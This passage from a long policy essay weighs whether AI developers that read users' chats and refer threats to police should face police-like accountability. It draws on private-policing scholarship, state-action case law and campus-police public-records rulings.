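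Supporters of leaving chats alone can answer that the FBI's percentage measures how many attackers talk about violence, when the relevant figure is how many people who talk about violence go on to attack someone. In the invented example, that share is tiny. They can also point out that criminals plan murders by phone and letter, yet most people don't want the phone company or the post office to check every message for such plans. This argument accepts that some people will die whom a referral might have saved.

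### Crisis services instead of police

A company can respond to a risk without calling the police. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher whose lab developed the AI therapy platform Therabot, would prefer more clinical oversight. He wants companies to manage the risk "rather than trying to hand them off to external parties," as Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine quoted him.

The 988 crisis line offers a partial model. It says fewer than 2% of its calls lead to an emergency dispatch, so a counselor usually talks to the person first and the police are a last resort. A company could offer a counselor to an enraged user who has no target, weapon or date. It could also notify a trusted contact, as ChatGPT already does for some adults at risk of suicide. The OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) noted that a false alert to a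 relative can breach a user's privacy and cause distress.

These alternatives suit some cases much better than others. A counselor may calm a person who is frightened by his own thoughts, but cannot protect a woman whose former partner has a detailed plan to kill her and does not want to talk. This is why Cheon and colleagues' eight criteria send self-harm cases to crisis support but allow referral to police when someone else is in danger.

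Alerts to relatives intrude on privacy as referrals do, because the company must first flag the user and, in most schemes, have staff read the chat. Only help that the chatbot offers within the conversation, such as a crisis number the user can ignore, fully respects its privacy.

On May 13, 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which users talk to its AI inside hardware that Meta cannot see into, as Christakis describes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). Meta cannot easily refer these conversations to the police or lose them in a data breach. It also cannot step in when a user describes a murder plan, and officers with a valid warrant are likely to find nothing to read. Meta's design therefore protects users' privacy more than EFF's rule would, because that rule still lets police read a chat with a warrant.

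## The case for treating developers like police

A company can do police work only if it can read its users' chats. OpenAI and Anthropic can read most of theirs, and both have reported users to police. Supporters of police-like duties accept that companies will do this. But they think duties should depend on the work being done, so a private body that does police work should answer for it much as the police do.

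The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When police look for dangerous people and decide whom to investigate, the law makes them stay within limits, keep records and answer to outsiders.
2. These duties exist because of what the work can do to people. A mistake can put an innocent person in a cell or leave a victim unprotected.
3. AI developers do some of this work, and their mistakes can have the same results.
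4. Developers should therefore carry similar duties for that part of their work, unless some difference between them and the police removes the reason for a duty.

The argument for treating developers like police applies best when they search for violent users. Banning a spammer is more like a bar turning away a customer, and a developer reporting a failure of its own system is more like a factory reporting a chemical leak.

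Critics can dispute the claim that the duties come from the work itself. A newspaper that investigates a murder can also ruin an innocent suspect, but few people think it needs a complaints board. Police carry special duties partly because they can arrest and shoot people, and because everyone has to pay for them and obey them. Supporters can answer that a person accused by a newspaper can read the story and sue, while a user may never learn that a company sent a chat to the police.

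### What democratic control adds

The closest precedent is private police, meaning people who do policing work for a private employer, with or without powers of arrest. Sklansky (1999) noted in *The Private Police* that private firms in the United States already employed more guards, patrol staff and detectives than federal, state and local governments combined.

Sklansky's *Private Police and Democracy* (2006) considers what a society loses when private firms take over policing. He concedes that the loss may be small, because reforms in the 1950s and 1960s shielded US police departments from political interference so well that many now seem to answer to nobody, and "community policing" has rarely given residents real control. Admirers of private police say the market keeps firms attentive to their customers. Sklansky responds with a question: "accountability to whom, and for what?" A police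 department at least sees its job as protecting everyone in its area, and voters can change how their city governs it.

He worries that private protection will weaken political support for public police who protect everyone. This worry applies only loosely to AI developers, because a referral protects whoever the user has threatened, whether or not that person is a customer. Still, legislators might spend less on public threat assessment teams if they assume that chatbot companies will catch attackers.

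Sklansky also fears that private policing will cut short the effort to make police departments more democratic internally. In a rough parallel, OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

Heydari is less worried about private involvement because he finds many of the same faults in public agencies. Private employers can usually dismiss staff more easily than a police department can, and private staff generally lack the legal immunity that protects officers from lawsuits. Private pressure can also improve public police. In the small town of Niota, an insurer threatened to withdraw coverage unless the town removed certain officers, and the town had to replace two-thirds of its force.

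Heydari recommends "parity," which means regulating a harm the same way whether a public or a private body causes it. Lawmakers could apply the Fourth Amendment's limits on arrest and detention to private police, make them collect data on stops and searches, and require them to disclose evidence that helps a defendant. He does not want private police treated exactly like public police, because it would be impractical, for example, to send every shop's security budget through a legislature, and some guards should not carry guns.

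Treating developers like police doesn't settle which companies to regulate first. Heydari's *Understanding Police Reliance on Private Data* would start with those that have the closest ties to the police. A firm that sells data to police departments has a strong incentive to make access easy. A firm that earns its money elsewhere may resist, as Apple did when the FBI wanted it to break into an attacker's iPhone.

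This test is for companies that receive demands from police. By it, OpenAI looks like one of the safer companies, because most of its income does not come from police. But when a company contacts police on its own initiative, its independence from them no longer protects the user, and no one else is there to do so.

### Why the Constitution rarely applies

Under the state action doctrine, the Constitution usually doesn't bind private companies. But a private guard who uses the state's authority can become a state actor, which the Constitution does bind. In *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), a private detective agency supplied the guard at a segregated amusement park, and the county had made him a deputy sheriff. He arrested Black protesters for trespassing. The Supreme Court threw out their convictions because he had acted with state authority, even though the park paid for his services and set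 the policy he enforced.

Doing work that resembles the government's is rarely enough to bind a private company to the Constitution. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a customer argued that an electricity company owed her a hearing before it cut her off. Although the state heavily regulated the company, the Supreme Court disagreed because supplying power was not a function "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State." In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court applied the same test to a private nonprofit that ran New York's public-access television channels, and stressed that very few functions meet it.

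Policing might count as an exclusively public function. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), the Court expressly left open whether a city could avoid constitutional limits by delegating police protection to private parties. But a developer's lawyers could reply that policing has never been exclusively public. Sklansky recounts that nineteenth-century police departments grew out of private patrols and detective services.

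Lower courts mostly look at the powers the state has granted. The Constitution's limits on police usually don't apply to ordinary guards, so guards need no legal cause to search someone and don't have to give the warnings that police give before questioning a suspect in custody. In *United States v. Day* (2010), a federal appeals court reached that result even for armed guards, licensed by Virginia, who had detained a man at an apartment complex.

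Sworn private police, whose powers come from a state statute, are more likely to count as state actors. In *Romanski v. Detroit Entertainment* (2005), casino security staff detained a 72-year-old woman who had picked up a five-cent token from a slot machine. Another appeals court held that the guard was a state actor because Michigan had given her the power to make arrests on the casino's premises.

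Miller (2025), in *Private Campus Police and the Fourteenth Amendment*, argues that sworn police at private universities are state actors. She would look first at the authority the statute gives the officers and then at how they used it. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia let private colleges have their own police. People have sued some of these forces for their records, with mixed results.

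Online platforms have won such cases more easily. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a conservative media organization complained that YouTube had restricted its videos. The appeals court held that YouTube did not become a state actor by opening its site to the public. An AI developer is in much the same position, with no statutory power of arrest. It might count as the government's agent if officials directed its searches. This possibility has mainly come up over child abuse material.

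Sklansky thinks some of this arbitrariness is unavoidable, because courts have to draw a line somewhere and the symbols of state power matter to people. Oddly, the line means that a casino guard who detains one gambler may have to respect the Constitution, while an AI developer that scans the conversations of hundreds of millions of people does not.

Supporters of police-like duties might not want courts to treat developers as the government. If a court treated OpenAI that way, its routine scanning could count as a mass search without a warrant, and the First Amendment would stop it from banning people for lawful but repellent speech. Victims would also gain little. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), police had not enforced a restraining order against a man who then killed his three daughters, and the Supreme Court held that their mother had no constitutional right to its enforcement.

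Legislators would therefore have to write the duties themselves. Private guards already work mostly under ordinary law, including contracts, local regulations and the rules on assault and false imprisonment. Their experience gives some idea of whether such law is enough.

### How three private forces answered to others

For *The Public Accountability of Private Police*, a Vera Institute of Justice report, Davis, Dadush and colleagues (2000) studied security forces in New York, Johannesburg and Mexico City. They interviewed managers, officers, public police and clients, and looked at how each force handled misconduct.

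The New York force worked for MetroTech, a business improvement district in downtown Brooklyn, where property owners pay an extra levy for services such as security. It had 28 officers and 26 cameras. The officers carried no guns but could make arrests, and made about six a year. Mostly they patrolled, gave directions, settled disputes and called the police.

Several outsiders could check the district and its officers. The city reviewed the district before renewing its contract every five years. A safety committee that included police commanders and corporate clients could question the managers. The police could also strip an officer of arrest powers, and did so after one handcuffed a student in a scuffle and failed to report it. The boy's parents went to the police, who arrested the officer. He later returned to work, away from students.

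Managers estimated that they had received only about six allegations of abuse in nine years, but MetroTech investigated most complaints itself and had no equivalent of a civilian review board. A 1995 city report found that 85% of business improvement districts settled complaints informally, without writing anything down. One district's board did not know about a lawsuit against it.

Sentry Security in Johannesburg had a problem much like a chatbot company's. Its control room received about 400,000 alarm signals a month from clients' homes and businesses, and up to 95% were false. Sentry sent its own officers to check, and called the police only when those officers confirmed an emergency. Elsewhere the police dealt with false alarms, which one superintendent estimated took up about two hours of an officer's working day.

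South Africa's regulator for the industry was weak. Companies and guards had to register with the Security Officers Board, which the industry paid for and dominated. Only two of its members came from outside the industry. It had 28 inspectors for the whole country, and most people did not know they could complain to it. Even so, it charged 1,349 guards and operators in a little over a year, and 528 of those cases led to prosecutions. A trade association set stricter standards than the Board did, but had no authority over companies that did not join.

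Most armed guards in Mexico City's banks were traditionally public police whom the banks paid for. This arrangement worked worst of the three. Banks could complain about an officer, but his police superiors decided what to do, and they seldom dismissed anyone. Some officers took part in robbing the banks. A mixed public and private company, founded in 1987 to improve matters, divided control further. Some of its officers used patrol cars meant for guarding banks to sell their services to nearby shops. Banks eventually turned to private guards and better alarms.

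Davis and colleagues conclude that outside control works mainly by giving employers a reason to supervise their own staff well. This gives some support to Stenning's argument in *Accountability for Private Policing* (2001) that critics overlook the many mechanisms that bind private police. It also suggests that putting developers' safety work under public officials would not be enough, since Mexico City's public officers were the least accountable.

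The evidence is thin, however. Three cases can't show how private police usually behave, and Sentry was unusual in letting researchers in. The New York researchers interviewed shopkeepers and staff at homeless shelters, but not the street peddlers and teenagers whom the officers moved along.

### The same tools for an AI developer

Davis and colleagues recommend that governments require training, written performance reviews and activity records, make employers liable for misconduct, and have an agency review each force regularly. The table adapts these and the other tools they describe.

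| Tool | How it worked for private police | What it would require of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | South African companies and guards had to register | Register its referral program and certify the staff who decide cases |
| Training | MetroTech recruits spent 96 hours at the New York police academy | A set course in threat assessment for anyone who can refer or dismiss a case |
| Contracts | New York reviewed MetroTech before each renewal | Meet conditions set by governments that buy its services, such as publishing its referral criteria |
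| Activity records | MetroTech officers scanned checkpoints, and managers checked the data daily | Log every chat that staff open, who opened it and what they decided |
| Complaint body | Neither MetroTech nor Sentry had an independent one | Submit to an outside body that hears complaints and reviews samples of referrals and refusals to refer |
| Civil suits | People could sue, but rarely did in Johannesburg or Mexico City | Pay damages for careless referrals and careless dismissals |
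| Industry standards | A trade association set stricter rules for its members | Follow a shared referral standard, with outside certification |

Some of these tools would work better on AI developers than others. A regulator can shut down a reckless guard company, but if it suspended a developer's referral program, real threats would go unreported. It would do better to withdraw the certificates of individual reviewers, as the New York police did with MetroTech's officer. Governments can impose rules by contract only on developers that sell to them. Developers sued over mistaken referrals could invoke the federal protection for good-faith disclosures, so legislators would have to decide whether careless developers should lose it.

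The complaint body would be the biggest change. It would have to pick cases itself rather than rely on complaints, because people often don't know that a company has reported them, and people the company failed to protect may be dead. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in a quarter, few enough for a small staff to read them all.

Refusals to refer are harder to check because there are probably far more of them. If reviewers dismissed 10,000 cases in a quarter and 50 of those decisions were seriously wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain one or two of the 50 on average, and about one time in five it would contain none. The body should therefore also read every case in which a reviewer recommended a referral and someone senior refused. Under that rule, it would have reviewed OpenAI's June 2025 decision within months, before anyone died, although it might have agreed with the company.

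Such a body would mean more strangers reading private conversations, but it could remove names first, and its sample would be tiny compared with what company staff already see. It would also need the power to order changes, which Heydari points out that civilian review boards for police rarely have. Copying that weakness would defeat the purpose. The Johannesburg example suggests that developers should not choose its members.

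### Testing the comparison

Unlike police, developers cannot arrest anyone or use force, so rules about handcuffs, firearms and questioning in custody have no use here. But much private policing consists of watching and then calling someone else. The guards at one Mexican bank had no guns and no power to arrest, and their main job was to press an alarm. A developer's referral to the police can still bring armed officers to a user's door, so the reasons for reviewing the decision to call them remain.

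Users can also leave, which nobody can do with a city police department. The threat of losing customers probably discourages companies from banning people carelessly, which weakens the case for police-like review of bans. It does much less to restrain referrals, because a user who doesn't know about a referral has no reason to leave, and most rival companies have vaguer policies than OpenAI's.

Someone whom a user threatens or falsely names as an accomplice may never have opened an account, so leaving doesn't help them. The Johannesburg study made a similar point, that market pressure is enough when a security firm affects only its clients but not when it also polices the public. *The Paradox of Private Policing* (Joh, 2004) is often cited for stressing that private police work for clients. Miller's main objection to private campus police is that 14 states and the District of Columbia let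 them operate off campus, where they police residents who have no say in how the university runs them.

Other differences call for stricter duties than private guards have. MetroTech's officers and cameras covered sixty acres of streets, where people know others can see them. A chatbot company can search what hundreds of millions of people have written about their illnesses, marriages and worst impulses. Most of the people its software flags will be harmless, so what the company keeps about them matters a great deal.

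The rules for police intelligence files are a better model here than those for guard companies. Under federal rules for certain shared criminal intelligence databases, an agency needs reasonable suspicion before it adds a person, and must revalidate or remove the entry within five years. A similar rule could require developers to delete the review files of users they have cleared, except for a small anonymous sample for the outside body.

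Unlike the police in most investigations, a developer also owns the product that may have contributed to the harm. When OpenAI's reviewers read a violent chat, they also read ChatGPT's replies, which could become evidence against the company. That gives OpenAI a reason to ban the user quietly, or to send the police only the user's half of the conversation, as the lawyer for the Brazilian defendant says happened in his client's case.

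Under Heydari's proposal on evidence that helps a defendant, a developer that refers a user to police would have to preserve the entire conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and give it to the defense if prosecutors bring charges. This need not conflict with Cheon and colleagues' rule that companies send police only what is necessary, because the full record would stay sealed unless there was a prosecution.

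The closest police parallel to this conflict of interest is a shooting by an officer, which many departments have an outside agency investigate. By the same reasoning, when someone commits an attack after discussing violence with a chatbot, the company should not decide which of its records are relevant.

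## Whether public-records laws open private police files

Public-records laws help people find out what a police department did, but they generally don't cover private companies. Someone who suspects that an AI developer wrongly reported a user therefore usually can't use these laws to get the company's files.

Private campus police are the closest test of whether public-records laws could cover private safety work. They are sworn officers who can make arrests, and many carry guns, but they work for a university. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a 2015 Justice Department report found that 38% of private colleges had officers with full arrest powers. Some patrol well beyond the campus. Moore's *Out from the Curtains of Secrecy* (2020) notes that the University of Chicago's force covers an area with about 65,000 residents, only about 15,000 of them students. Moore, a lawyer at a press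 freedom group, thinks the public should be able to see such forces' records.

The case for access is stronger for private police than for AI developers, because a campus officer, unlike a developer's reviewer, can handcuff a stranger on a public street. If public-records laws don't cover the officer's files, they are unlikely to cover the reviewer's.

### The Ohio and Indiana rulings

In January 2014, Anna Schiffbauer, an editor at a student news site, asked the police at Otterbein University in Ohio for reports on people whose cases had gone to the local mayor's court. Otterbein refused because it was a private university. Schiffbauer sued, and in *State ex rel. Schiffbauer v. Banaszak* (2015) the Supreme Court of Ohio voted four to three to order the police chief to produce the records.

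Ohio's records law covers any body "established by the laws of this state" to exercise "any function of government." The majority found that Otterbein's police met both conditions. They enforced the criminal law, which is a basic function of government, and had the same power as city officers to search, detain and arrest people. The department existed only because a state statute let private colleges set up police forces. Otterbein objected that by this reasoning every corporation would be a public office, since corporations exist under state law. The court replied that a private body can be a public office when it does the government's work, as it had earlier held about a private fire company.

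Justice O'Donnell, dissenting, thought the majority had confused "by" with "under," because state law allowed Otterbein to create a police department, but the university created it. He also pointed out that Schiffbauer could have gotten the same records from the mayor's court.

The Indiana case began when Paula Lavigne, a reporter for the sports network ESPN, was investigating whether police gave prominent college athletes special treatment. She asked campus police at ten universities for incident reports. Nine eventually supplied documents, but Notre Dame, the only private university on her list, refused her request, which covered 275 student-athletes.

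ESPN won in Indiana's Court of Appeals but lost unanimously in the state supreme court. Justice Massa (2016), in *ESPN, Inc. and Paula Lavigne v. University of Notre Dame Police Department*, started from the statute's definition of a law enforcement agency as "an agency or a department of any level of government" that investigates crimes or arrests people. Nobody disputed that Notre Dame's officers did this work. But the university's trustees had created the department and could expand or restrict its powers at will, so the court concluded that it was an agency of the university rather than the government. The statute's examples, such as the state police, were also all governmental.

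Massa also worried that a ruling for ESPN could open the records of the entire university, because the police department was not a separate body. Moore finds this unconvincing, since the Court of Appeals had already explained that only the department's police work would be subject to the law.

The two forces were very similar, and Massa attributed the different results to the wording of the statutes. The test under Ohio's law is what a body does, while Indiana's definition also requires the body to be part of a government.

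An AI developer probably wouldn't have to release its files under either law. Indiana's law would exclude it for the same reason it excludes Notre Dame. In Ohio, a requester could argue that looking for planned violence is a function of government, but no state law established OpenAI to do it.

Connecticut uses a more flexible test, which weighs how far a body performs a governmental function, how much public money it gets, how closely the government is involved in it, and whether the government created it. In 2008 the state's Freedom of Information Commission applied this test to Yale University's police and opened their law enforcement records, mainly because the officers could detain and arrest people throughout New Haven. An AI developer's staff have no such power, the government did not create the company, and most of its money comes from customers. A developer could easily fail the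 test even if the commission agreed that detecting threats is a governmental function.

### The states that allow access

In 2016 the Student Press Law Center, a US nonprofit that defends student journalists, counted six states that required private campus police to open records: Connecticut, Georgia, North Carolina, Ohio, Texas and Virginia. By 2020 Moore had counted eight, adding Utah and Wisconsin.

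| State | Year | How access came about |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 2006 | Statute, a year after a court ruled for Mercer University |
| Connecticut | 2008 | Commission ruling against Yale |
| North Carolina | 2013 | Statute, during a student journalist's suit against Elon University |
| Wisconsin | 2014 | Statute |
| Ohio | 2015 | Court ruling against Otterbein |
| Texas | 2015 | Statute, after officers at Rice University beat a suspect |
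| Virginia | 2015 | Statute |
| Utah | 2019 | Statute, during a newspaper's suit over Brigham Young University's police |

In 2019, Maryland's legislature let Johns Hopkins University set up a police force but required it to release records that relate solely to law enforcement, according to Jackson and LoMonte's *Policing Transparency*. Counting this law, which covers only one university, would bring the list to nine states, a minority of the 28 that, by Miller's count, let private colleges have their own police. In 2006, Massachusetts's highest court ruled that Harvard's police records were not public.

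Indiana is hard to classify. In 2017 its legislature overrode the governor's veto and declared private campus police public agencies, but the law opened little beyond records created "solely for a law enforcement purpose" that relate to arrests or jailings. Luke Britt, the state official who advises on records disputes, called it "transparency in name only" in the Student Press Law Center's *Experts say Indiana's private university police transparency law has no teeth* (2017). Moore therefore leaves Indiana off the list.

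North Carolina's statute grew out of a request by a student journalist at Elon for a report on a fellow student's arrest. The journalist lost in the state's court of appeals, and the state supreme court then split three to three. In June 2013 the legislature made the release of certain records a condition of certifying a campus police force. Private universities helped write the bill, which lets them keep salaries, emails and internal memos confidential.

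Under this design, the state grants police powers and requires disclosure in return, so no court has to decide whether a university is a public body. No government certifies AI developers to report their users, but Congress gives providers something similar when it lets them send communications to the police in an emergency. Congress could make that permission conditional on publishing certain records, if courts decide that the Stored Communications Act, which grants the permission, covers chatbots.

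Since September 2015, Texas has treated private campus police as governmental bodies for information "relating solely to law enforcement activities." Legislators made the change after two universities refused to release documents about incidents in 2013. Rice officers had hit a suspected bicycle thief with batons 13 times in 20 seconds, and an officer at the University of the Incarnate Word had shot and killed a student.

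### The suit over Brown University's police

Rhode Island may be the next state to decide whether its public-records law covers private police files. In June 2025 the ACLU of Rhode Island sued Brown University on behalf of two journalists after the university's police refused to give them arrest reports. Noble Brigham, then a student reporter, had asked for reports on a man whom officers had repeatedly charged with trespassing and breaking and entering. Michael Bilow of Motif Magazine had asked for reports on 41 students arrested at a protest in a university building.

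The state's records law gives the ACLU a stronger textual argument than ESPN had. The law covers private bodies "acting on behalf of and/or in place of any public agency," and the ACLU argues that sworn officers with powers of arrest act in place of a city police force. Brown answers that its police belong to a private university and have limited jurisdiction. The state attorney general had sided with Brown when the journalists complained.

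Brown also argued that the case was moot because the journalists could get the reports from the city of Providence. On March 24, 2026, Judge Shannon Signore refused to dismiss the suit, so it will continue to a decision on the merits. The press had not reported a decision by early December.

A win for the ACLU would probably not extend to AI developers. Providence would have to police Brown's streets if the university didn't, so it is fairly natural to say that campus officers act in place of city officers. But no public agency would read ChatGPT conversations if OpenAI stopped, and none could lawfully do so on the same scale without a warrant.

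### What requesters received

A right of access has often given requesters less than they hoped for. For *Despite public interest in increased police transparency*, the Student Press Law Center asked 30 private universities for reports on campus crimes. Seventeen refused and ten never replied. The three that released records, Yale, Emory and Duke, were all in states that required them to do so.

Emory's reports on car thefts described each crime in several paragraphs. Duke's robbery reports were much thinner. They gave the time, date and place, and some omitted the victim's name.

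In a more sensitive case, a senior Duke administrator hit a parking attendant with his car, and the attendant alleged that he then used a racial slur, which he denied. The student newspaper got only the front page of the police report, which listed the victim, time and place and described the incident as "concerned behavior." Duke's police chief said the paper had everything the law required and that "nobody releases the full report." By Jackson and LoMonte's account, he was right about the law, because statutes in North Carolina, Texas and Virginia require the release of only the first page of an incident report.

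A front page shows that something happened, but usually not whether officers handled it well. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a line recording that it reported a user for a violent threat on a certain day. Canadians would have learned very little from such a line about OpenAI's June 2025 decision, because the dispute was about what the user wrote and why leaders overruled their staff.

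Universities in Texas also used the law's procedures to delay releasing records. An agency that thinks a record is exempt must ask the attorney general for an opinion, which can add up to 45 days. According to the Student Press Law Center's *Access delayed*, the Center asked the ten largest private universities for reports on drug and alcohol offenses in February 2016, and nine sought an opinion. Several argued that the reports did not relate "solely" to law enforcement because the university also used them for student discipline. The attorney general had rejected that argument the day before the Center sent its requests. The attorney general issued opinions nine to twelve weeks after the requests, mostly ordering the universities to release the records. Baylor University also sought permission to withhold a blank copy of its police report form.

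Indiana Wesleyan University took the same argument further after its police arrested a student in 2019 for allegedly threatening others on campus. It told a requester that none of its police records existed solely for law enforcement. In *Steven J. Porter v. Indiana Wesleyan University Police Dep't*, Britt concluded that the university had broken the law, because an officer creates an arrest record to document an arrest, however the university uses it later. "We do not have secret police in Indiana," he wrote. His opinions are only advisory.

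The word "solely" would keep more records closed in a law for AI developers. When a reviewer opens a flagged chat, the company is usually enforcing its own usage rules as well as looking for danger. It could truthfully say that it created nearly every review file partly for its own purposes, and Britt's distinction between creating a record and using it would not help a requester. Legislators would have to define the records by what they contain, such as any decision about whether to contact police.

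### Crime statistics under the Clery Act

All US colleges, public or private, that take part in federal student aid must also publish crime data under the Clery Act of 1990. They must keep a daily crime log, warn students promptly about continuing threats, and publish an annual security report with three years of crime statistics. The log needs to give only the nature, date, time and general location of each crime, and the outcome if the college knows it, so it doesn't have to name anyone or describe what officers did.

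The Department of Education can fine colleges that break these rules. In 2024 Liberty University, a private institution in Virginia, agreed to pay a record $14 million, partly for failing to disclose information about campus crimes (Associated Press, *Lawsuit against Brown University sparks debate on campus police secrecy*, Ocean State Media).

Colleges have a reason to undercount crime, since high figures may put off applicants and donors. A 2014 Columbus Dispatch investigation found that most universities' crime statistics were so misleading that they gave students and parents false reassurance. Fines and press investigations can't show how much crime the statistics miss overall, because they cover only the colleges that someone examined.

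Journalism students at Tarleton State University in Texas compared the university's published crime data with police records and found that the data left out sexual offenses, assaults and burglaries. The university faced a $110,000 fine. The students could request the records because Tarleton State is a public university. At a private university in most states, they would have had no police records to check the statistics against.

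Statistics can still reveal a problem if they are detailed enough. After complaints of racial profiling, the University of Chicago began in 2015 to publish details of each traffic stop and street interview, including the person's race. Journalists at the Chicago Reporter found that Black people made up more than 90% of the street interviews but less than 60% of the area's population. The university chose what to publish, and its decision to release the data took momentum away from a bill that would have put its police under the state's records law. The bill had passed the Illinois House but never became law.

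If OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report listed each referral with the type of threat, the country and the result, researchers could look for patterns that the company had missed or preferred not to mention. If it gave only totals, readers would learn less than they could from a Clery log, and legislators might still conclude that the problem was solved. Canada's Bill C-34 would come closer to the Clery Act by making reporting on police referrals compulsory, but anyone checking the figures would need access to the underlying cases.

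### Which of a developer's records could be opened

A records law for AI developers would have to treat some files very differently from others, because the files most useful for checking a decision are also the most private.

| Record | What outsiders could check | Risk to users | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral threshold and criteria | Whether the rule is reasonable and when it changed | Low, though attackers could learn what to leave out | Public, except for the workings of the detection software |
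| Counts of flags, reviews, dismissals and referrals | How selective each stage is | Low, unless the counts cover very small places | Public |
| Outcomes of referrals | How often police found a real danger | Low as totals | Public, with data from the police |
| Case summaries without identifying details | Whether reviewers apply the rule consistently | Moderate, because friends or relatives may recognize someone | A delayed sample |
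| Full chats, names and reviewers' notes | Whether a particular decision was right | Severe | An outside review body or a court |

The first three kinds of record could provide details missing from OpenAI's single figure of "over 200" referrals. A dated copy of every version of the criteria would show when OpenAI loosened its threshold, which is unclear from Ann O'Leary's letter. The number of flags would show whether reviewers had a few hundred cases or a hundred thousand.

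A Massachusetts case suggests that a log can be made public without exposing the people in it. In September 2026 a judge ordered the state police to release audit records showing how officers search a database of license plate readings, with the plate numbers removed, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts Court Rules State Police Must Disclose License Plate Reader Locations* (2026). A developer could release a similar log of when staff opened users' chats and why. The ACLU had sought the police records for more than five years, so a right to records may do little without a deadline for releasing them.

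Removing names from a chat protects people much less than removing them from a log, because a user who mentions her job, her divorce and her son's illness may still be recognizable to everyone who knows her. Ordinary police records can also expose people when they are released carelessly. The arrest reports that Duke gave the Student Press Law Center included the arrested people's social security numbers.

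Ordinary police records laws are also a poor guide to what should stay private. They generally make an arrested person's name public, so that the state cannot lock people up in secret, and often let police withhold details of an open investigation. Applying these rules to referrals could make public the names of people whom a company had reported by mistake, while hiding the reasoning behind the mistake. Most of those people would never have been arrested, and only the company and the police would otherwise know about the report. A better rule would always keep the names private and release the reasoning after a set period.

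### Getting referrals from the police

The public can already get some private police files because private forces send copies to public ones. The dissent in the Otterbein case and Brown's motion to dismiss both relied on this. Vanderbilt University and American University told the Student Press Law Center to ask the city police for records. In Massachusetts, campus forces must send the state police monthly reports on warrants and felonies, and the public can request those reports even though Harvard's own files are closed.

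The copies don't always reach the public agency that should have them. Rhode Island law requires Brown's police to send all their arrest records to the Providence police. When Bilow asked the city for the protest reports, it said it had none. Paper copies had gone to the city's lawyers for the prosecution, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *ACLU, University spar in court over public access to DPS arrest records* (2026). A city spokesperson called this unusual. In the Indiana Wesleyan case, the county sheriff's office sent the requester back to the campus police, who then refused the request.

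An AI company's referral can also lead to police records, such as the arrest report in the Florida case. A reporter could ask a police department for every tip it has received from OpenAI or Anthropic. Requesting these records does not require a new law or a ruling that a developer is a public body.

Public-records requests have serious limits, however. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the departments that receive its tips, so a requester has to guess among thousands. Tips to the FBI fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which exempts many investigative records. The police file contains only what the company sent, so in a case like the Brazilian one it may lack the chatbot's replies. Legislators can also exempt records from disclosure, as California did with AI companies' safety incident reports.

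Legislators could instead require police to log each tip from an AI company and publish yearly totals, along with what officers found. Police departments are already public bodies, so nobody would need to argue about whether the company counts as one. Police also know the outcomes, which developers usually don't. With these figures, researchers could estimate how many tips concern real dangers and compare the police totals with the companies' own.

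A police log would still miss every case that a company decided not to report, such as the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025.

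## Whose interests private policing serves

Whether a company reports a user may depend on who is in danger. In 2026 The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, read city police records and found that Anthropic had reported several users for threatening the company. Any employer would want the police to know about such threats, but most can't read the private conversations of the people who threaten them, and they don't decide whether the police hear about threats to strangers.

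Scholars of private police have long studied a similar problem, because guards and store detectives also do police work for whoever pays them.

### Police work for a client

Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that private police do much of what public police do, but for goals that their clients set. A store detective's job, for example, is to prevent losses, while a city detective's is to enforce the law. Prosecuting a thief may not help the store prevent losses, since it takes staff away to testify and may put the store in the news. Private police therefore often settle matters without prosecutors or courts, for example when a thief returns the goods or an employee is fired.

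In the 1970s, guards at Disney World in Florida stopped three men over counterfeit fifty-dollar bills and took them to an office. The guards found nine more bills in a book that one of the men handed over, and had shop staff identify the men through a one-way mirror. A court convicted all three. They argued that the guards had violated the Fourth Amendment, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 1977, partly because nobody could enter the park without its owners' consent.

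Disney's guards handled bad driving on its roads privately. They gave traffic citations only to Disney employees. A citation carried no fine, but it went into the employee's personnel file, and the company decided what to do about it. Other drivers got a warning, and guards told the sheriff's deputies only about those who kept offending.

Rob Sipkema died in a crash after Disney's guards chased him at high speed. His parents sued for the guards' operations manual under Florida's public-records law and lost. A judge in the 1997 case thought the guards did the work of a "night watchman" rather than a police officer. Joh finds that description badly out of date for an 800-member force that answers 911 calls and investigates crimes up to the point of arrest. She blames the law's failure to account for such policing partly on a presumption she calls "the centrality of arrest." Rules triggered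 by an arrest have little effect on guards who settle things in other ways.

Private settlement can become coercive. Several US retailers, including Walmart, worked with Corrective Education Company, which offered people accused of shoplifting a course costing several hundred dollars as an alternative to facing the police. San Francisco's city attorney sued, and in 2017 a judge ruled that the practice was extortion under California law.

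Universities also have reasons to handle misconduct internally. In 2016 a law firm hired by Baylor University's board found that football staff had diverted complaints against players away from campus discipline and the criminal process. For similar reasons, colleges have often underreported crime in the statistics they publish under the Clery Act.

A private settlement can have benefits, such as sparing a first-time shoplifter a criminal record. But the client chooses the outcome, and that choice may leave other people worse off. A chatbot ban, for example, ends the company's problem with the user, as OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge shooter did for a while, but it does not make the people the user might hurt any safer.

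In *Managing the Boundary Between Public and Private Policing*, a paper for the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, Sparrow (2014) assumes that private interests will "rarely, if ever" fully match public ones. He still thinks it is pointless to be for or against private security in general, and wants public police to help shape private arrangements so that they serve the public.

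One reason for the mismatch is that paying customers decide where protection goes, even when the officers are public. San Francisco lets businesses pay for police officers' time. According to *Here's How Much San Francisco Tech Companies Pay for Police Protection*, one security firm paid more than $1.2 million in 2024 for police coverage of three Apple stores. Sparrow notes that people disagree about whether private policing makes protection more equal or less equal, though most writers expect it to hurt the poor.

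Personal contacts matter too. Sparrow cites the sociologist Gary Marx, who warned in 1987 that private security firms were full of former police and federal agents. An insurance executive told Marx that if those former officers couldn't get information directly, "there are their friends." An AI developer with good police contacts can probably get police to look into a threat against its office faster than most people could.

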